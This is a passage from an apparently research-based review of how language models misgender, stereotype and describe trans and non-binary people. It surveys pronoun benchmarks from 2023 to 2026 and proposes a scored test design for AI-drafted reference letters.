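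Studying real letters also raises privacy concerns. Some non-binary people accept *she* at work and use *they* elsewhere, so asking a department to record every applicant's gender identity could expose people who have chosen not to share it. The risk is greater when numbers are small. If a programme had only one non-binary applicant in a year, a published average for non-binary applicants would describe that person's letters. Tests that use invented candidates avoid these problems.

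Treating "non-binary" as one group is a harder problem to deal with. Dev and colleagues warn that a single third category is counterproductive, and one of their respondents called it a form of erasure. Of their 19 respondents, who could choose more than one term, fourteen described themselves as non-binary, six as genderqueer and six as agender. Six used more than one set of pronouns. An average over letters for "non-binary candidates" could hide large differences between letters for people who use *they* and letters for people who use *xe*, just as an average over all women can hide a bias against Black women.

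Researchers can avoid the worst of this by reporting results for the cue they tested, such as the pronoun *they*, rather than for all non-binary people. This is a partial solution, because any fixed list of cues will omit somebody, and Dev and colleagues question whether software should represent gender as separate categories at all. But testing only men and women has the same fault to a greater degree, since it omits everyone else.

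The strongest argument for binary tests is that nearly all candidates are men or women, so even a small bias between them could affect many people. Mao and colleagues set their study in orthopaedic surgery, where women make up only 8% of practising surgeons in the United States. A team with money for only one careful experiment could reasonably spend it on that disparity if it says plainly which groups it tested.

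This justifies individual studies better than it justifies the field's overall balance. When about nine in ten papers on gender already compare only men and women, another one will usually add less than an early study of a neglected group. Ghosh and Wilson warn of what other researchers have called "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system is fair on the few characteristics that people test but biased on the rest. Their figures also complicate the case for more research on gender. Of the 189 papers they reviewed, 151 studied gender, 57 race or ethnicity and 39 age, and they name caste and stuttering among the subjects that few researchers have examined. If the aim is to help people whom current tests ignore, non-binary candidates are among the groups with a strong claim.

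## How models refer to and describe trans and non-binary people

Researchers who test more than two genders have mostly used short sentences, rewritten texts and stories. Their work covers three failures that could also occur in a reference letter. Suppose a recommender asks a model for a letter about Alex, an engineer who uses *they*.

- Wrong pronoun: the request gives Alex's pronouns, but the draft reads "Alex redesigned the pump, and he trained two colleagues to maintain it."
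- Unstated gender: the request refers only to "the applicant", but the draft reads "She is one of the most careful engineers I have supervised."
- Description by identity: the request mentions that Alex is non-binary, and the draft praises Alex's "courage in living authentically" but leaves out the pump.

Each failure needs its own check. A program can find a wrong pronoun by comparing the draft with the request. If the request doesn't state a gender, any gender in the letter is a guess, even if it is correct. A letter that describes someone by their identity can have every pronoun correct, so finding this problem requires a human reader or a comparison with letters for other candidates.

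### Pronoun tests in 2023

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models use a person's stated pronouns. Each item gave a person's name and pronouns, then a sentence about them with a gap. For example, a model told that Aamari uses *xe* had to complete "Could you lend it to ___?" with *xem*. The eleven options were the matching grammatical forms of *he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns, and the researchers counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

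The 19 models, all small by later standards, were right 75.9% of the time for *he* and *she*, 34.2% for *they* and 7.7% for neopronouns. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, so the models tended to avoid neopronouns rather than choose at random. Scores for *they* varied widely. In the OPT family of models, a version with 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 21.2%, and one with 6.7 billion scored 94.2%.

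The models often went by a person's name instead of the stated pronoun. When an item gave *he*, they followed it 92.1% of the time for men's names but only 34.7% for women's names. When it gave *she*, they followed it 91.4% of the time for women's names and 44.2% for men's. The models could therefore use the wrong pronoun for a trans man who has kept a name such as Margaret. Mao and colleagues could not have found this problem in the letters they collected, because no name in them conflicted with its pronoun.

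In *I'm fully who I am*, Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023) had models continue a text, which is closer to drafting a letter than filling a gap is. They built a set of prompts called TANGO from sentences in the Nonbinary Wiki, such as one about an actor called Casey and "their roles in film". The table shows how often the models kept using the pronoun in the prompt. Human raters judged the text from the first three models.

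| Model | *He* or *she* | *They* | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 96% | 95% | 74% |

OPT's result for neopronouns looks better than it is, because the model often just repeated the prompt. ChatGPT did much better than the older models. By early 2023 it handled *they* about as well as *he* and *she*, but it still got about a quarter of the neopronoun prompts wrong.

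These figures may overstate models' accuracy with pronouns in a text as long as a letter. Ovalle and colleagues' automatic check compares only the first pronoun in the new text with the one in the prompt, so a letter that began correctly with *xe* and switched to *he* two lines later would pass.

Recommenders may not notice such an error when proofreading either, especially if they have never seen *xem* in print. In a trial run, the human raters misjudged 45% of the neopronoun items, and a short lesson reduced this to 17%.

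The three older models also used *they* more consistently for someone described at a distance, such as "the cellist in my orchestra", than for a person with a name. The difference was about one percentage point in one model and 45 points in another. English speakers have long used *they* for people they don't know well, so the training text probably has more examples of that use. Reference letters are a harder case because they are about a named person the writer knows.

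### Why neopronouns are harder

One reason is that neopronouns are rare in the text that models learn from. Hossain and colleagues counted the documents containing each pronoun in C4, a large collection of web pages used for training. *He* and its other forms appeared in 552.7 million documents, about 220 times as many as the 2.5 million that contained *xe* and its other forms.

Like the Wikipedia counts mentioned earlier, these figures overstate how often neopronouns appear as pronouns in the training data. *Co* appeared in 172 million documents, but one of the top results was a list of towns in Colorado, whose abbreviation is "CO". Frequent exposure to a string of letters helps a model little if the string is seldom a pronoun. The models chose *co* correctly only 2.1% of the time, compared with 18.1% for *thon*, which appeared in only 2.1 million documents.

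The second reason is tokenisation, the step that divides text into the tokens a model works with. Many models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, until it has a vocabulary of a set size. Common words such as *his* end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces, so *xem* becomes *x* and *em*.

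Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, measured the difference with a statistic called fertility:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

The ten forms of *he* and *she* take 12 tokens, because only *himself* and *herself* split in two. Their fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is therefore 1.2. The nine sets of neopronouns in the study have 45 forms, which take 84 tokens, a fertility of about 1.87. A fragment such as *em* also occurs in unrelated words, so a model learns much about it that has nothing to do with pronouns.

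The researchers tested four small models from the Pythia family, which split neopronouns in this way. The models chose *xe* correctly less than 1% of the time. They also preferred the wrong grammatical form of it (such as *xem* where the sentence needed *xe*) in at least 76% of tests, compared with 3% to 8% for *he*. In 85% to 95% of tests they treated *xe* as a noun, preferring a version with an extra word before it, as in "the xe" or "those xe". The models made more of these grammatical errors with the pronouns they most often got wrong.

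That correlation does not prove that split tokens cause misgendering, since rarity could cause both. To test this, the researchers gave each form of a neopronoun its own token and trained the models further on text containing neopronouns. The best result was 58.4% correct, compared with 14.1% after further training with the ordinary tokens. Both results followed extra training on neopronouns, so the difference is good evidence that splitting neopronouns into several tokens contributes to misgendering.

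### The same test in 2025

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) updated the test by Hossain and colleagues and ran it on five newer models, in the versions available in July 2025. The table shows the percentage of gaps each model filled correctly without seeing any examples first. The 2023 column shows the average for the 19 older models.

| Pronoun | 2023 average | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen-Turbo | DeepSeek V3 |
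|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *he* | 75.4 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 21.0 |
| *she* | 76.3 | 95.2 | 94.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 15.7 |
| *they* | 34.2 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 64.4 | 24.0 |
| *xe* | 14.1 | 96.1 | 100 | 71.5 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| *thon* | 18.1 | 95.9 | 99.8 | 78.7 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| *vi* | 1.0 | 95.3 | 92.9 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 1.2 |
| All eight neopronouns | 7.7 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 73.9 | 61.8 | 30.7 |

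The two strongest models no longer did worse with neopronouns than with other pronouns, and Claude 4 Sonnet did better with *xe* than with *he*. Rarity and fragmentation make neopronouns harder to learn, but a capable model can still learn them. The two Qwen models did clearly worse with neopronouns than with *he* and *she*, so results in 2025 depended heavily on the model.

DeepSeek V3's scores need a different explanation, because a model that writes fluent English can use *he*. Its score of 21% for *he* suggests that it misunderstood the task or answered in an unexpected form. Tang and colleagues' suggestion that DeepSeek and Qwen may have had less English training text would hardly explain this failure. A few worked examples in the prompt raised DeepSeek's scores to 77.9% for *he*, 99.7% for *they* and an average of 89.1% for neopronouns. A recommender using a weaker model could try the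 same remedy by including a sample sentence with the candidate's pronouns.

A high score for single gaps doesn't guarantee a correct letter. In Mao and colleagues' letters for Eric, about 6% of the words were male words such as *he* and *his*, or roughly 18 in a letter of 300 words. If a model gets each pronoun right 98.2% of the time, as GPT-4o did with *they*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 18 is

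1 − 0.982¹⁸ ≈ 0.28

The real figure is probably lower, because a model that has already written "they" several times has a pattern to copy. But it could also be higher, because a letter usually mentions other people.

### When the text mentions someone else

A letter about Alex might also mention a supervisor, a teammate and the recommender's own work. The tests described so far have only one person in each item, so the model never has to keep two people's pronouns apart. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) tested whether models can do this in short passages. A passage might refer to a technician as *he*, add a sentence about a customer who uses *she*, and then mention the technician again, leaving a blank for the pronoun.

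*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no errors on these passages. Even without the extra sentence, models were most accurate with *he*, followed by *she*, *they* and *xe*, in that order. The 2024 study found that even the largest models of the time could not do the task reliably.

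Newer models may not have solved this problem. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) cites work from the same year in which models trained to reason step by step still barely beat chance on passages about several people. The nearly perfect scores on the 2025 test are therefore poor evidence of how models handle pronouns in letters, which often mention colleagues. A letter might start correctly with "Xe joined Dr Patel's laboratory" and then use Dr Patel's pronoun for Alex.

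Mewes and colleagues studied the same problem in German, where gender affects articles and nouns as well as pronouns. A male vet is *der Tierarzt* and a female vet is *die Tierärztin*. Some German speakers use newer forms that include every gender, such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*, and neopronouns such as *xier* and *en*. A model therefore has more chances to misgender someone in a German letter than in an English one, and traditional German has no gender-neutral equivalent of "the vet".

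The researchers wrote passages with four kinds of noun and four sets of pronouns, and tested seven models. When a passage did not state the vet's pronoun, the models matched *er* (he) and *sie* (she) to the noun almost perfectly but almost never chose a neopronoun, even after a gender-inclusive noun. They could use neopronouns that the passage had introduced. Across all passages that stated the pronoun, which included up to five sentences about someone else, average accuracy was 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie*, 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. The results for *xier* varied much more than those for *er*, so their similar averages do not imply equal reliability.

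In German, the models' accuracy fell sharply when a passage mentioned a second person, even though the noun and article repeat the pronoun's gender and could have helped the models tell people apart. When the passage included one sentence about the second person, 57% to 86% of errors, depending on the model, came from using the other person's pronoun. The three people who checked a sample of the passages made no errors.

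None of the seven models was a chatbot or a reasoning model. The researchers also compared the probabilities of fixed options instead of reading what the models wrote, and these two methods can give different results. Their findings still show that an English test is a poor guide to letters in German. The right answer is also less settled in German, because the language has no generally accepted gender-neutral forms, and some non-binary speakers use *dey* or no pronoun at all.

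### Genders that nobody stated

Recommenders often ask a model to improve a rough draft instead of writing from scratch. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of rewriting affects gender. They had 100 English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts, each about a person with a certain name, title, occupation or family role. Some texts used *he* or *she*, some used *they*, and some had no pronoun. In late April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text in a journalistic style and to make it funnier.

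When a text used *he* or *she*, the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added a gender that followed stereotypes, using *she* for a nurse and *he* for a doctor. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", they chose *he* more often than *she*.

One text describing the plans of a Mrs. Thompson used *they* for her throughout. GPT-4o changed this to *she* ("she has meticulously managed all details") but kept *they* in a quotation from a colleague. Titles such as "Mrs." and family roles such as "husband" led to the most errors. A rewriting tool has no reason to change the pronoun used in the original text. Still, some of these cases are debatable, since most people called "Mrs." use *she*, and a writer may use *they* without meaning that it is the person's own pronoun.

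These results complicate the advice to leave a candidate's gender out of the prompt. If a recommender writes only "the candidate" and mentions that they are a nurse, the model may use "she" in the draft. The recommender would probably notice and correct a wrong pronoun, but the guess may also have affected how the model described the candidate. Telling the model to use "the candidate" throughout might prevent this, although the study did not test such an instruction.

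The models sometimes also turned one person into several. When a text used *they* to complain about a journalist, Gemini's version mocked "these 'journalists'". Another text was about a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, and the rewrite was about "the Jacksons". In a letter, this error could credit a candidate's work to a group, as respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues feared. Such errors were uncommon, since all the additional errors the researchers noted, including these, affected 2.2% of the data.

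*ProText* has no neopronouns, and its texts average 66 words, about a fifth the length of a typical letter. It is still the closest of these tests to what recommenders do, because the models had to write whole texts from someone else's notes.

Tang and colleagues also studied how models infer gender, but they counted inferring it from pronouns as correct. Each of their 19,800 items had a name and a pronoun, as in "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often." The model had to say whether Alex was male, female or non-binary. GPT-4o gave the expected answer 99.2% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 91.4%, but when a person with a woman's name used *he*, it answered "male" only 41.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B scored 52.8% on the same items. So for some models, names could still outweigh pronouns in 2025.

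A high score on this task is not clearly good. The expected answer for anyone who uses *xe* was "non-binary", but Hossain and colleagues point out that pronouns do not determine gender identity. A woman may use *xe*, and a non-binary person may use *he*. The models also had no option to answer that the sentence left the person's gender unclear. In a letter, it is safest to use the stated pronoun and infer nothing else from it.

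### Stereotypes and associations

Ovalle and colleagues also used TANGO to study how models react to a person's gender identity. They gave GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT sentence openings such as "Cypress is genderfluid and", and used a program called Perspective to flag rude or disrespectful continuations. It flagged 16% of continuations for genderfluid people and 11% for genderqueer people, compared with 4% for women and 0.5% for men. The rates for "non-binary" and "transgender" were both 3%, slightly lower than for women. The average across all trans and non-binary identities, 6%, hides these differences.

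About 99% of the models' references to genitals came in text about trans and non-binary people. The study's design explains part of this imbalance. Seven of the nine genders in the results were trans or non-binary, so equal treatment would have given about 78% if each gender had the same number of prompts. These three models are long obsolete, and the researchers did not run this part of the study on ChatGPT.

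Insults are unlikely in a reference letter from a current chatbot. A subtler bias is more plausible, and Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, looked for one in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. They gave each model ten words at a time, five positive and five negative, and had it match every word with either "cisgender" (not transgender) or "transgender". The score for a category of words was

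Bias = N_t / (P_t + N_t) + P_c / (P_c + N_c) − 1

Here P and N are the numbers of positive and negative words that the model matched with "transgender" (t) or "cisgender" (c). Suppose a model matches four negative words and one positive word with "transgender", and one negative word and four positive words with "cisgender". The score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model matched every negative word with "transgender" and every positive word with "cisgender".

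In both English and Spanish, most scores were above zero. The pattern was consistent for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. The models showed no bias when the researchers asked them directly, so a developer who only asked a model whether it was prejudiced would miss the problem.

A bias about truthfulness or risk would matter in a reference, since employers want to know whether they can trust a candidate. But the test required the models to assign every word to a group, so it measured which group they associated with each word, not whether they would produce such a judgement unprompted. The test also named both groups, whereas few requests for a letter contain the word "transgender" and even fewer contain "cisgender".

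In a second experiment, the models had to give a medical appointment to one of two patients, one cisgender and one transgender. The OpenAI and Gemini models chose the transgender patient more often for HIV tests and mental health care. Most models preferred the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care, although trans men may need both. Adding symptoms of equal urgency weakened these preferences but did not remove them. More relevant facts seemed to reduce the bias, as biographies did in prompts for letters.

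### What people objected to

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, asked people what they thought of how ChatGPT writes about different genders. They first had ChatGPT 3.5 write short stories about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" in situations such as buying a car, going through college or applying for jobs. They collected 40 stories for each of the four descriptions.

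ChatGPT always used *they* for the non-binary characters, so a pronoun test would have found nothing wrong, but the plots differed by gender. Men wanted jobs and had to deal with unemployment. Women were often short of money or coping with rejection. Non-binary characters often wanted to promote inclusion or express their true selves, and their most common difficulty was other people misgendering them. In one story, a car symbolized the character's "fluid identity".

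The contrast was in the hardship that the characters had to overcome, which counting words would not have revealed. "Resilience" appeared 21 times in connection with non-binary characters, a count between those for women (27) and men (16).

When the prompt mentioned only "a person", ChatGPT used *she* in 22 stories, *he* in 15 and no pronoun in three. It never used *they*, which would have left the character's gender open.

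Between February and September 2024, the researchers interviewed 25 people (nine non-binary or trans people, eight women and eight men) about a selection of these stories. Several of the non-binary and trans participants found the stories about non-binary people condescending. One objected that a story about applying for jobs reduced the character's identity "to a struggle". Another thought it might lead readers to see trans people as "overly sensitive". One of the women complained that the text was "not talking about their strength for the job", which would be a serious fault in a reference letter.

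Two of the men, however, found nothing wrong with the stories about non-binary people, and one called the plot realistic. Some non-binary participants liked the neutral stories about "a person", while others felt these left out people like them. They wanted ChatGPT to mention gender identity, but as one part of a fuller character.

One participant, who has an androgynous name, had noticed in ordinary use that ChatGPT kept replacing the name with women's names. In a reference letter, this would get the candidate's name wrong and imply a gender the user hadn't stated.

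The study had only nine participants, who cannot represent all trans and non-binary users, and each read only a few stories. The prompts also made the problem more likely, because "non-binary" was the only detail they gave ChatGPT about the character. A request for a reference letter would usually include a job and some achievements, and it might give the candidate's pronouns without mentioning their identity. It is unknown whether a pronoun alone would lead a model to write about identity.

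What a test of prejudice can detect also depends on who chooses what to test. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) based its test material on a survey of more than 100 German-speaking queer people, because most existing tests are in English and prejudices vary between cultures. A test of ChatGPT's stories written without trans and non-binary people might have checked only for insults and missed the condescension that participants noticed.

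### No measurements of reference letters

No published study appears to have measured reference letters for candidates who use *they* or neopronouns. The work on trans and non-binary people has used fill-in-the-blank sentences, short rewrites, word matching, appointments and stories. The *ProText* rewrites, which tested *they* but not neopronouns, and the ChatGPT stories about applying for jobs are the closest to reference letters.

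The clearest evidence of improvement is in how models use stated pronouns in simple sentences about one person. The best models of mid-2025 handled *they* and neopronouns about as well as *he* and *she*, which no model in the 2023 tests did. If Alex's recommender states the pronouns and the letter mentions nobody else, a leading chatbot will probably use the right ones. It is unclear whether models have also improved at writing about several people, at writing about someone whose gender is unstated, or in how they describe people of different gender identities, because researchers have not run the same tests of these on older and newer models.

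Newer versions have since replaced all the chatbots in these tests. The tests of ChatGPT's stories used a version from February 2024, and the tests of rewriting and stated pronouns used models from April and July 2025. The study of implicit bias appeared in 2026 but tested models of the same generation, such as GPT-4o. Newer models may do better on any of these tasks, as models did with pronouns between 2023 and 2025.

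Nobody knows whether letters for candidates who use *they* are as agentic as letters for men and women with the same record, or how selectors would react to them. A letter could use *xe* correctly in every sentence and still present the candidate as a brave person instead of a good engineer. Detecting that would require checking the pronouns and also applying the methods used to compare letters for men and women.

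## What a broader test of generated letters would need

The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) covers several kinds of unequal treatment and is the closest template for a letter test that checks both pronouns and wording. Shan, Diana and Zhou tested 22 language models with eleven sets of pronouns: *he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns.

### Seven tests and one score

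GIFI is the plain average of seven scores, each from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly fair. For pronoun recognition, a model continues sentences that already use a person's pronoun, and a program checks which pronouns the model writes. Three scores measure whether the model's continuations differ in sentiment, rudeness or meaning when only the pronoun in the opening changes. Two more record which pronoun the model supplies after prompts such as "My friend is a doctor". For the maths score, the model solves 100 problems, each in eleven versions that differ only in their pronouns.

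GPT-4o had the highest index, 0.73, and Vicuna, a small model from 2023, had the lowest, 0.49. Three models tied at 0.67 but had quite different results on the separate tests. Shan and colleagues ran these tests between July 2024 and May 2025, so newer models may do better.

| Score | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Same sentiment | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
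| Same level of rudeness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Similar meaning | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Stereotyped traits and hobbies | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Occupations | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Maths | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GIFI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The index gives pronoun recognition and maths equal weight, but someone drafting a letter for a candidate who uses *xe* would care far more about pronoun recognition. The separate scores can also mislead. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored low on pronoun recognition partly because almost half of its continuations had no pronouns, rather than incorrect ones.

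The pronoun score also rewards consistency more than accuracy:

GDR = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the model's average accuracy across the eleven sets of pronouns and σ is the standard deviation. A model that was right only 20% of the time with every set would score a perfect 1, while one that was always right with *he* and *she* and right 80% of the time with the other nine sets would score 0.92. The maths score uses the same formula, so Llama 2 scored 0.81 despite solving only 14% of the problems.

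The scores for stereotypes and occupations measure how close a model comes to using *he*, *she* and each of the eight neopronouns equally often, leaving out *they*. A model that split its guesses evenly between *he* and *she* would score only about 0.6, and writing *they* to avoid guessing would not raise a model's score. These scores are also easy to misread. In an appendix, Shan and colleagues describe Phi-3's 0.72 for stereotypes as a sign of strong stereotyping, though by their formula it is the fairest result of all 22 models.

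A model would write different continuations even if it got the same prompt twice. The scores for sentiment, rudeness and meaning do not subtract this variation, so it can look like bias.

A school choosing a drafting tool would learn more from a few separate results, each with a plain meaning, than from a single number. One such result is the percentage of letters with a wrong pronoun. Shan and colleagues defend a single number as easy to interpret and compare, and a school might well want one.

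### When two ways of scoring disagree

Researchers test a model's use of pronouns either by comparing the probabilities it gives to fixed options or by reading what it writes. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, checked whether the two methods give the same answer. They took three existing sets of pronoun tests, converted each for use with both methods, and ran them on six open models with *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*.

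One item introduces Reise, who is stoic and uses the pronoun *xe*, and continues with a sentence that has a blank for the pronoun. In the probability version, the researchers fill the blank with each pronoun and check which complete passage the model gives the highest probability. In the generation version, they cut the passage off before the blank and let the model continue.

The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with *xe*. The 80% agreement may be unimpressive, because two methods that marked 90% and 88% of items correct would agree about 80% of the time by chance. The correlation between the methods was close to zero on the test with stated pronouns, and moderate (0.40 to 0.76) on a test whose blanks came from sentences the models had written.

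The probability method's result can differ from what a model writes, because a model does not always write its most probable word. Suppose it gives *xe* a probability of 60%, *he* 25%, *she* 10% and *they* 5%. Under the probability method, the model's answer is *xe*, which counts as correct. But if the model chooses at random according to these probabilities, it will use a wrong pronoun 40% of the time. The probability method also uses the words after the blank, which the model might never have written.

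Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the generated texts and found problems that the automatic check had missed or misjudged. Like Ovalle and colleagues' check, the automatic check covered only the first pronoun, so it missed later errors. It also counted pronouns for other people as errors, and in one case flagged "them" when the word referred to things. Some texts had no pronouns because the model kept repeating the person's name. Others misgendered people without using a pronoun. For example, when Elizabeth's pronoun was *he*, some models produced text saying that Elizabeth was a girl.

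The generated texts were only about 50 tokens long, and a full letter is longer, so it could contain many more such errors. Subramonian and colleagues recommend matching the test to the way people will use the model. For reference letters, that means generating whole letters and having people read at least some of them.

### A concrete design

A letter test could start with the candidate's record as a list of notes, such as "led redesign of cooling pump, 2024" and "trained two new colleagues". Notes need no pronouns, so the record can stay the same in every version. This avoids the garbled biographies that pronoun-swapping software produced in the 2023 study.

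Only two lines of the notes would change between versions. One would give a name that is typically feminine, typically masculine or neutral. The other would give the candidate's pronouns as *he*, *she*, *they* or *xe*, or would be left out. Three kinds of name and five pronoun conditions make 15 versions of each record. The study would need many names of each kind, since Kaplan and colleagues' results for Mary and James differed from their results for a hundred names of each gender.

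Some versions pair a typically feminine name with *he*, or a typically masculine one with *she*. Kotek and colleagues left such pairs out of their rewriting test because the people writing the texts found them confusing. A letter test should include them, since trans men who have not changed their names also need reference letters.

Stating a person's pronouns in the request may change the letter. Subramonian and colleagues found more unnecessary gendered words in texts generated from prompts that stated someone's pronouns than in texts from prompts that simply used them in a sentence. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether they gave a name, so the statement may not be the cause. But *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* found that models change which pronouns they use when a prompt signals a gender test. The requests should therefore read like ones a busy teacher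 or manager would type.

Researchers could repeat part of the test with notes written as prose, using the pronouns without announcing them. However, a model may take an unexplained neopronoun for a mistake. When Shan and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 a maths problem about someone who uses *vi*, the model focused on whether "vi" was a person, a pronoun or a typing error.

Each letter would get five separate scores.

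| Score | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|
| Pronoun accuracy | A wrong pronoun for the candidate anywhere in the letter |
| Unstated gender | Any gendered word for the candidate when the notes give no pronouns |
| Agency | The share of sentences that present the candidate as leading, deciding or achieving |
| Unsupported claims | Facts about the candidate that are not in the notes |
| Needless mention of identity | A remark about the candidate's gender that has nothing to do with the job |

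When measuring pronoun accuracy, researchers should report letters with no pronouns separately from letters with correct pronouns. A letter that repeats "Alex" in every sentence doesn't misgender the candidate, but it reads oddly and may make the candidate stand out. Researchers should also count *they* as an error for a candidate who uses *she*, since the letter test states the candidate's pronouns. Kotek and colleagues always accept neutral pronouns, but they note that using one for someone who has asked for *he* or *she* may be misgendering, and that trans people often experience it as a slight.

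When no pronouns were given, the models in Shan and colleagues' study never used a neopronoun and seldom used *they* for someone with a particular occupation. Claude 4 Sonnet chose *she* 72% of the time and *he* 26%. People will disagree about whether these guesses are errors. Most people named Hannah use *she*, so many recommenders would see nothing wrong with "she" in Hannah's letter, but the model has no such evidence about Alex. Reporting the results by type of name lets readers apply either standard. The notes given to the model should also leave out spouses and partners, because the model may guess gender from them. In Kotek and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was given a sentence in which Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband" and wrote "her husband".

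Before scoring agency, the researchers should replace every pronoun for the candidate with a neutral marker. Ordinary text probably contains very few sentences with *xe*, and a classifier trained on it might score those sentences differently for that reason alone. To check for this, they could score one letter several times, changing only its pronouns, so that any difference in score would come from the classifier.

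The score for unsupported claims should exclude ordinary praise, which the 2023 study counted as hallucinated content. It should include cases where the model credits a candidate's work to a group. Calling the candidate "a proud non-binary engineer" is both unnecessary and unsupported, because the notes never mention gender identity.

### Why singular *they* breaks word counts

In a letter for someone who uses *he*, a program can find most of the candidate's pronouns by searching for *he*, *him* and *his*. A similar search for *they*, *them* and *their* fails for someone who uses *they*, because these words can also refer to other people or things. In "Alex designed two valves and tested them before the team met, and they passed," *them* refers to the valves and *they* could refer to the valves or the team, so counting these words would not show how often the letter refers to Alex.

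The problem also affects letters for people who don't use *they*. If a model wrongly calls Eric *they*, a search for the word can't distinguish the error from correct references to his colleagues. Verbs also change with *they*, so a list of agentic words that included *leads* but not *lead* would undercount agentic language in letters that use the pronoun.

A scorer therefore has to work out whom each *they* refers to. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and language models to classify 174 uses of *they* from Reddit as plural, singular for nobody in particular ("any expert worth their salt"), or singular for a specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote of 48 people was right 86.2% of the time, though the best individual scored 95.7%.

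A model could therefore do much of the scoring, but its scores would need checking. The best model was significantly worse at recognising *they* for a specific person than at recognising the plural, and most uses in these letters would refer to a specific person. At an error rate of 5.5%, the model would misclassify about one of the roughly 18 pronouns for the candidate in a 300-word letter. Letters are tidier than Reddit comments, which should help, but Hartmann had left out the truly ambiguous uses. Those matter in a letter because its readers may also be unable to tell who won the prize.

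### How many letters

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gap in agency of d = 0.27, the estimate for ChatGPT's letters in 2023. The number of letters in each condition is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the desired chance of detection. For a single comparison at the usual threshold, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so n is about 216.

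Five pronoun conditions make ten pairs to compare, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.005. This raises z₁ to 2.81 and n to about 366 letters per condition, or 1,830 in total. Sixty-one records would be enough, with 15 versions of each record and two letters per version. Two letters from the same request show how much letters vary when nothing has changed, which GIFI does not measure.

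This number may be higher than necessary. All the versions share the same records, so researchers can compare letters within each record and ignore differences between records. If the agency scores of letters from the same record had a correlation of 0.5, and pronouns had the same effect on every record, about half as many letters would be enough.

The number may also be too low. Rescoring the 2023 letters with a better classifier suggested a gap of about 0.17, which would take about 4,600 letters to detect. The test is also weak at detecting whether a name changes the effect of a pronoun. For example, with 122 letters for each combination of name type and pronoun, it could reliably detect a difference between the *he*–*she* gaps for feminine and masculine names only if that difference were at least about half a standard deviation.

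Pronoun errors need a different calculation because they may be rare. If none of the 366 letters for candidates who use *they* contained a wrong pronoun, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.8% (3/366).

Researchers would need fewer letters, about 1,530, if they compared each condition only with *he*, for a total of four comparisons. But that would treat men as the standard, and it would not directly test whether candidates who use *xe* get weaker letters than those who use *they*. A single variance score across all five groups, like the one in Wan and Chang's benchmark, would avoid multiple comparisons but could not show which groups got weaker letters.

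Generating 1,830 letters takes little time compared with reading them. At two minutes a letter, one person would need about 61 hours, and a second reader would have to check a sample. A model could screen the letters first, as long as people also read some of the letters it passed.

### Which identities to include, and who decides

Pronouns are easy to vary, but some people use several sets, accept any, or prefer none, as Dev and colleagues point out. A model that has learned to use *xe* may still fail when a candidate asks for a letter that alternates between *she* and *they*. The five conditions don't cover any of these cases or test how a model treats a candidate whose notes say that she is trans.

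Adding a single "non-binary" category would help. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), most of the statistically significant effects of gender on several models' accuracy involved the non-binary label, so testing only men and women would have missed most of them. But differences within that category can be large. The strongest models in Shan and colleagues' study were right more than 90% of the time with *they*, but rarely more than half the time with neopronouns such as *ae* and *thon*.

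Some of the reasons for testing only a few conditions are practical. Adding a second neopronoun would bring the number of pairs to compare to 15 and require about 520 more letters. A fixed list also lets researchers compare this year's models with last year's. But pronouns keep changing, so a fixed list will leave out more people over time. As a compromise, every study could use the same core conditions, along with a smaller set that researchers revise.

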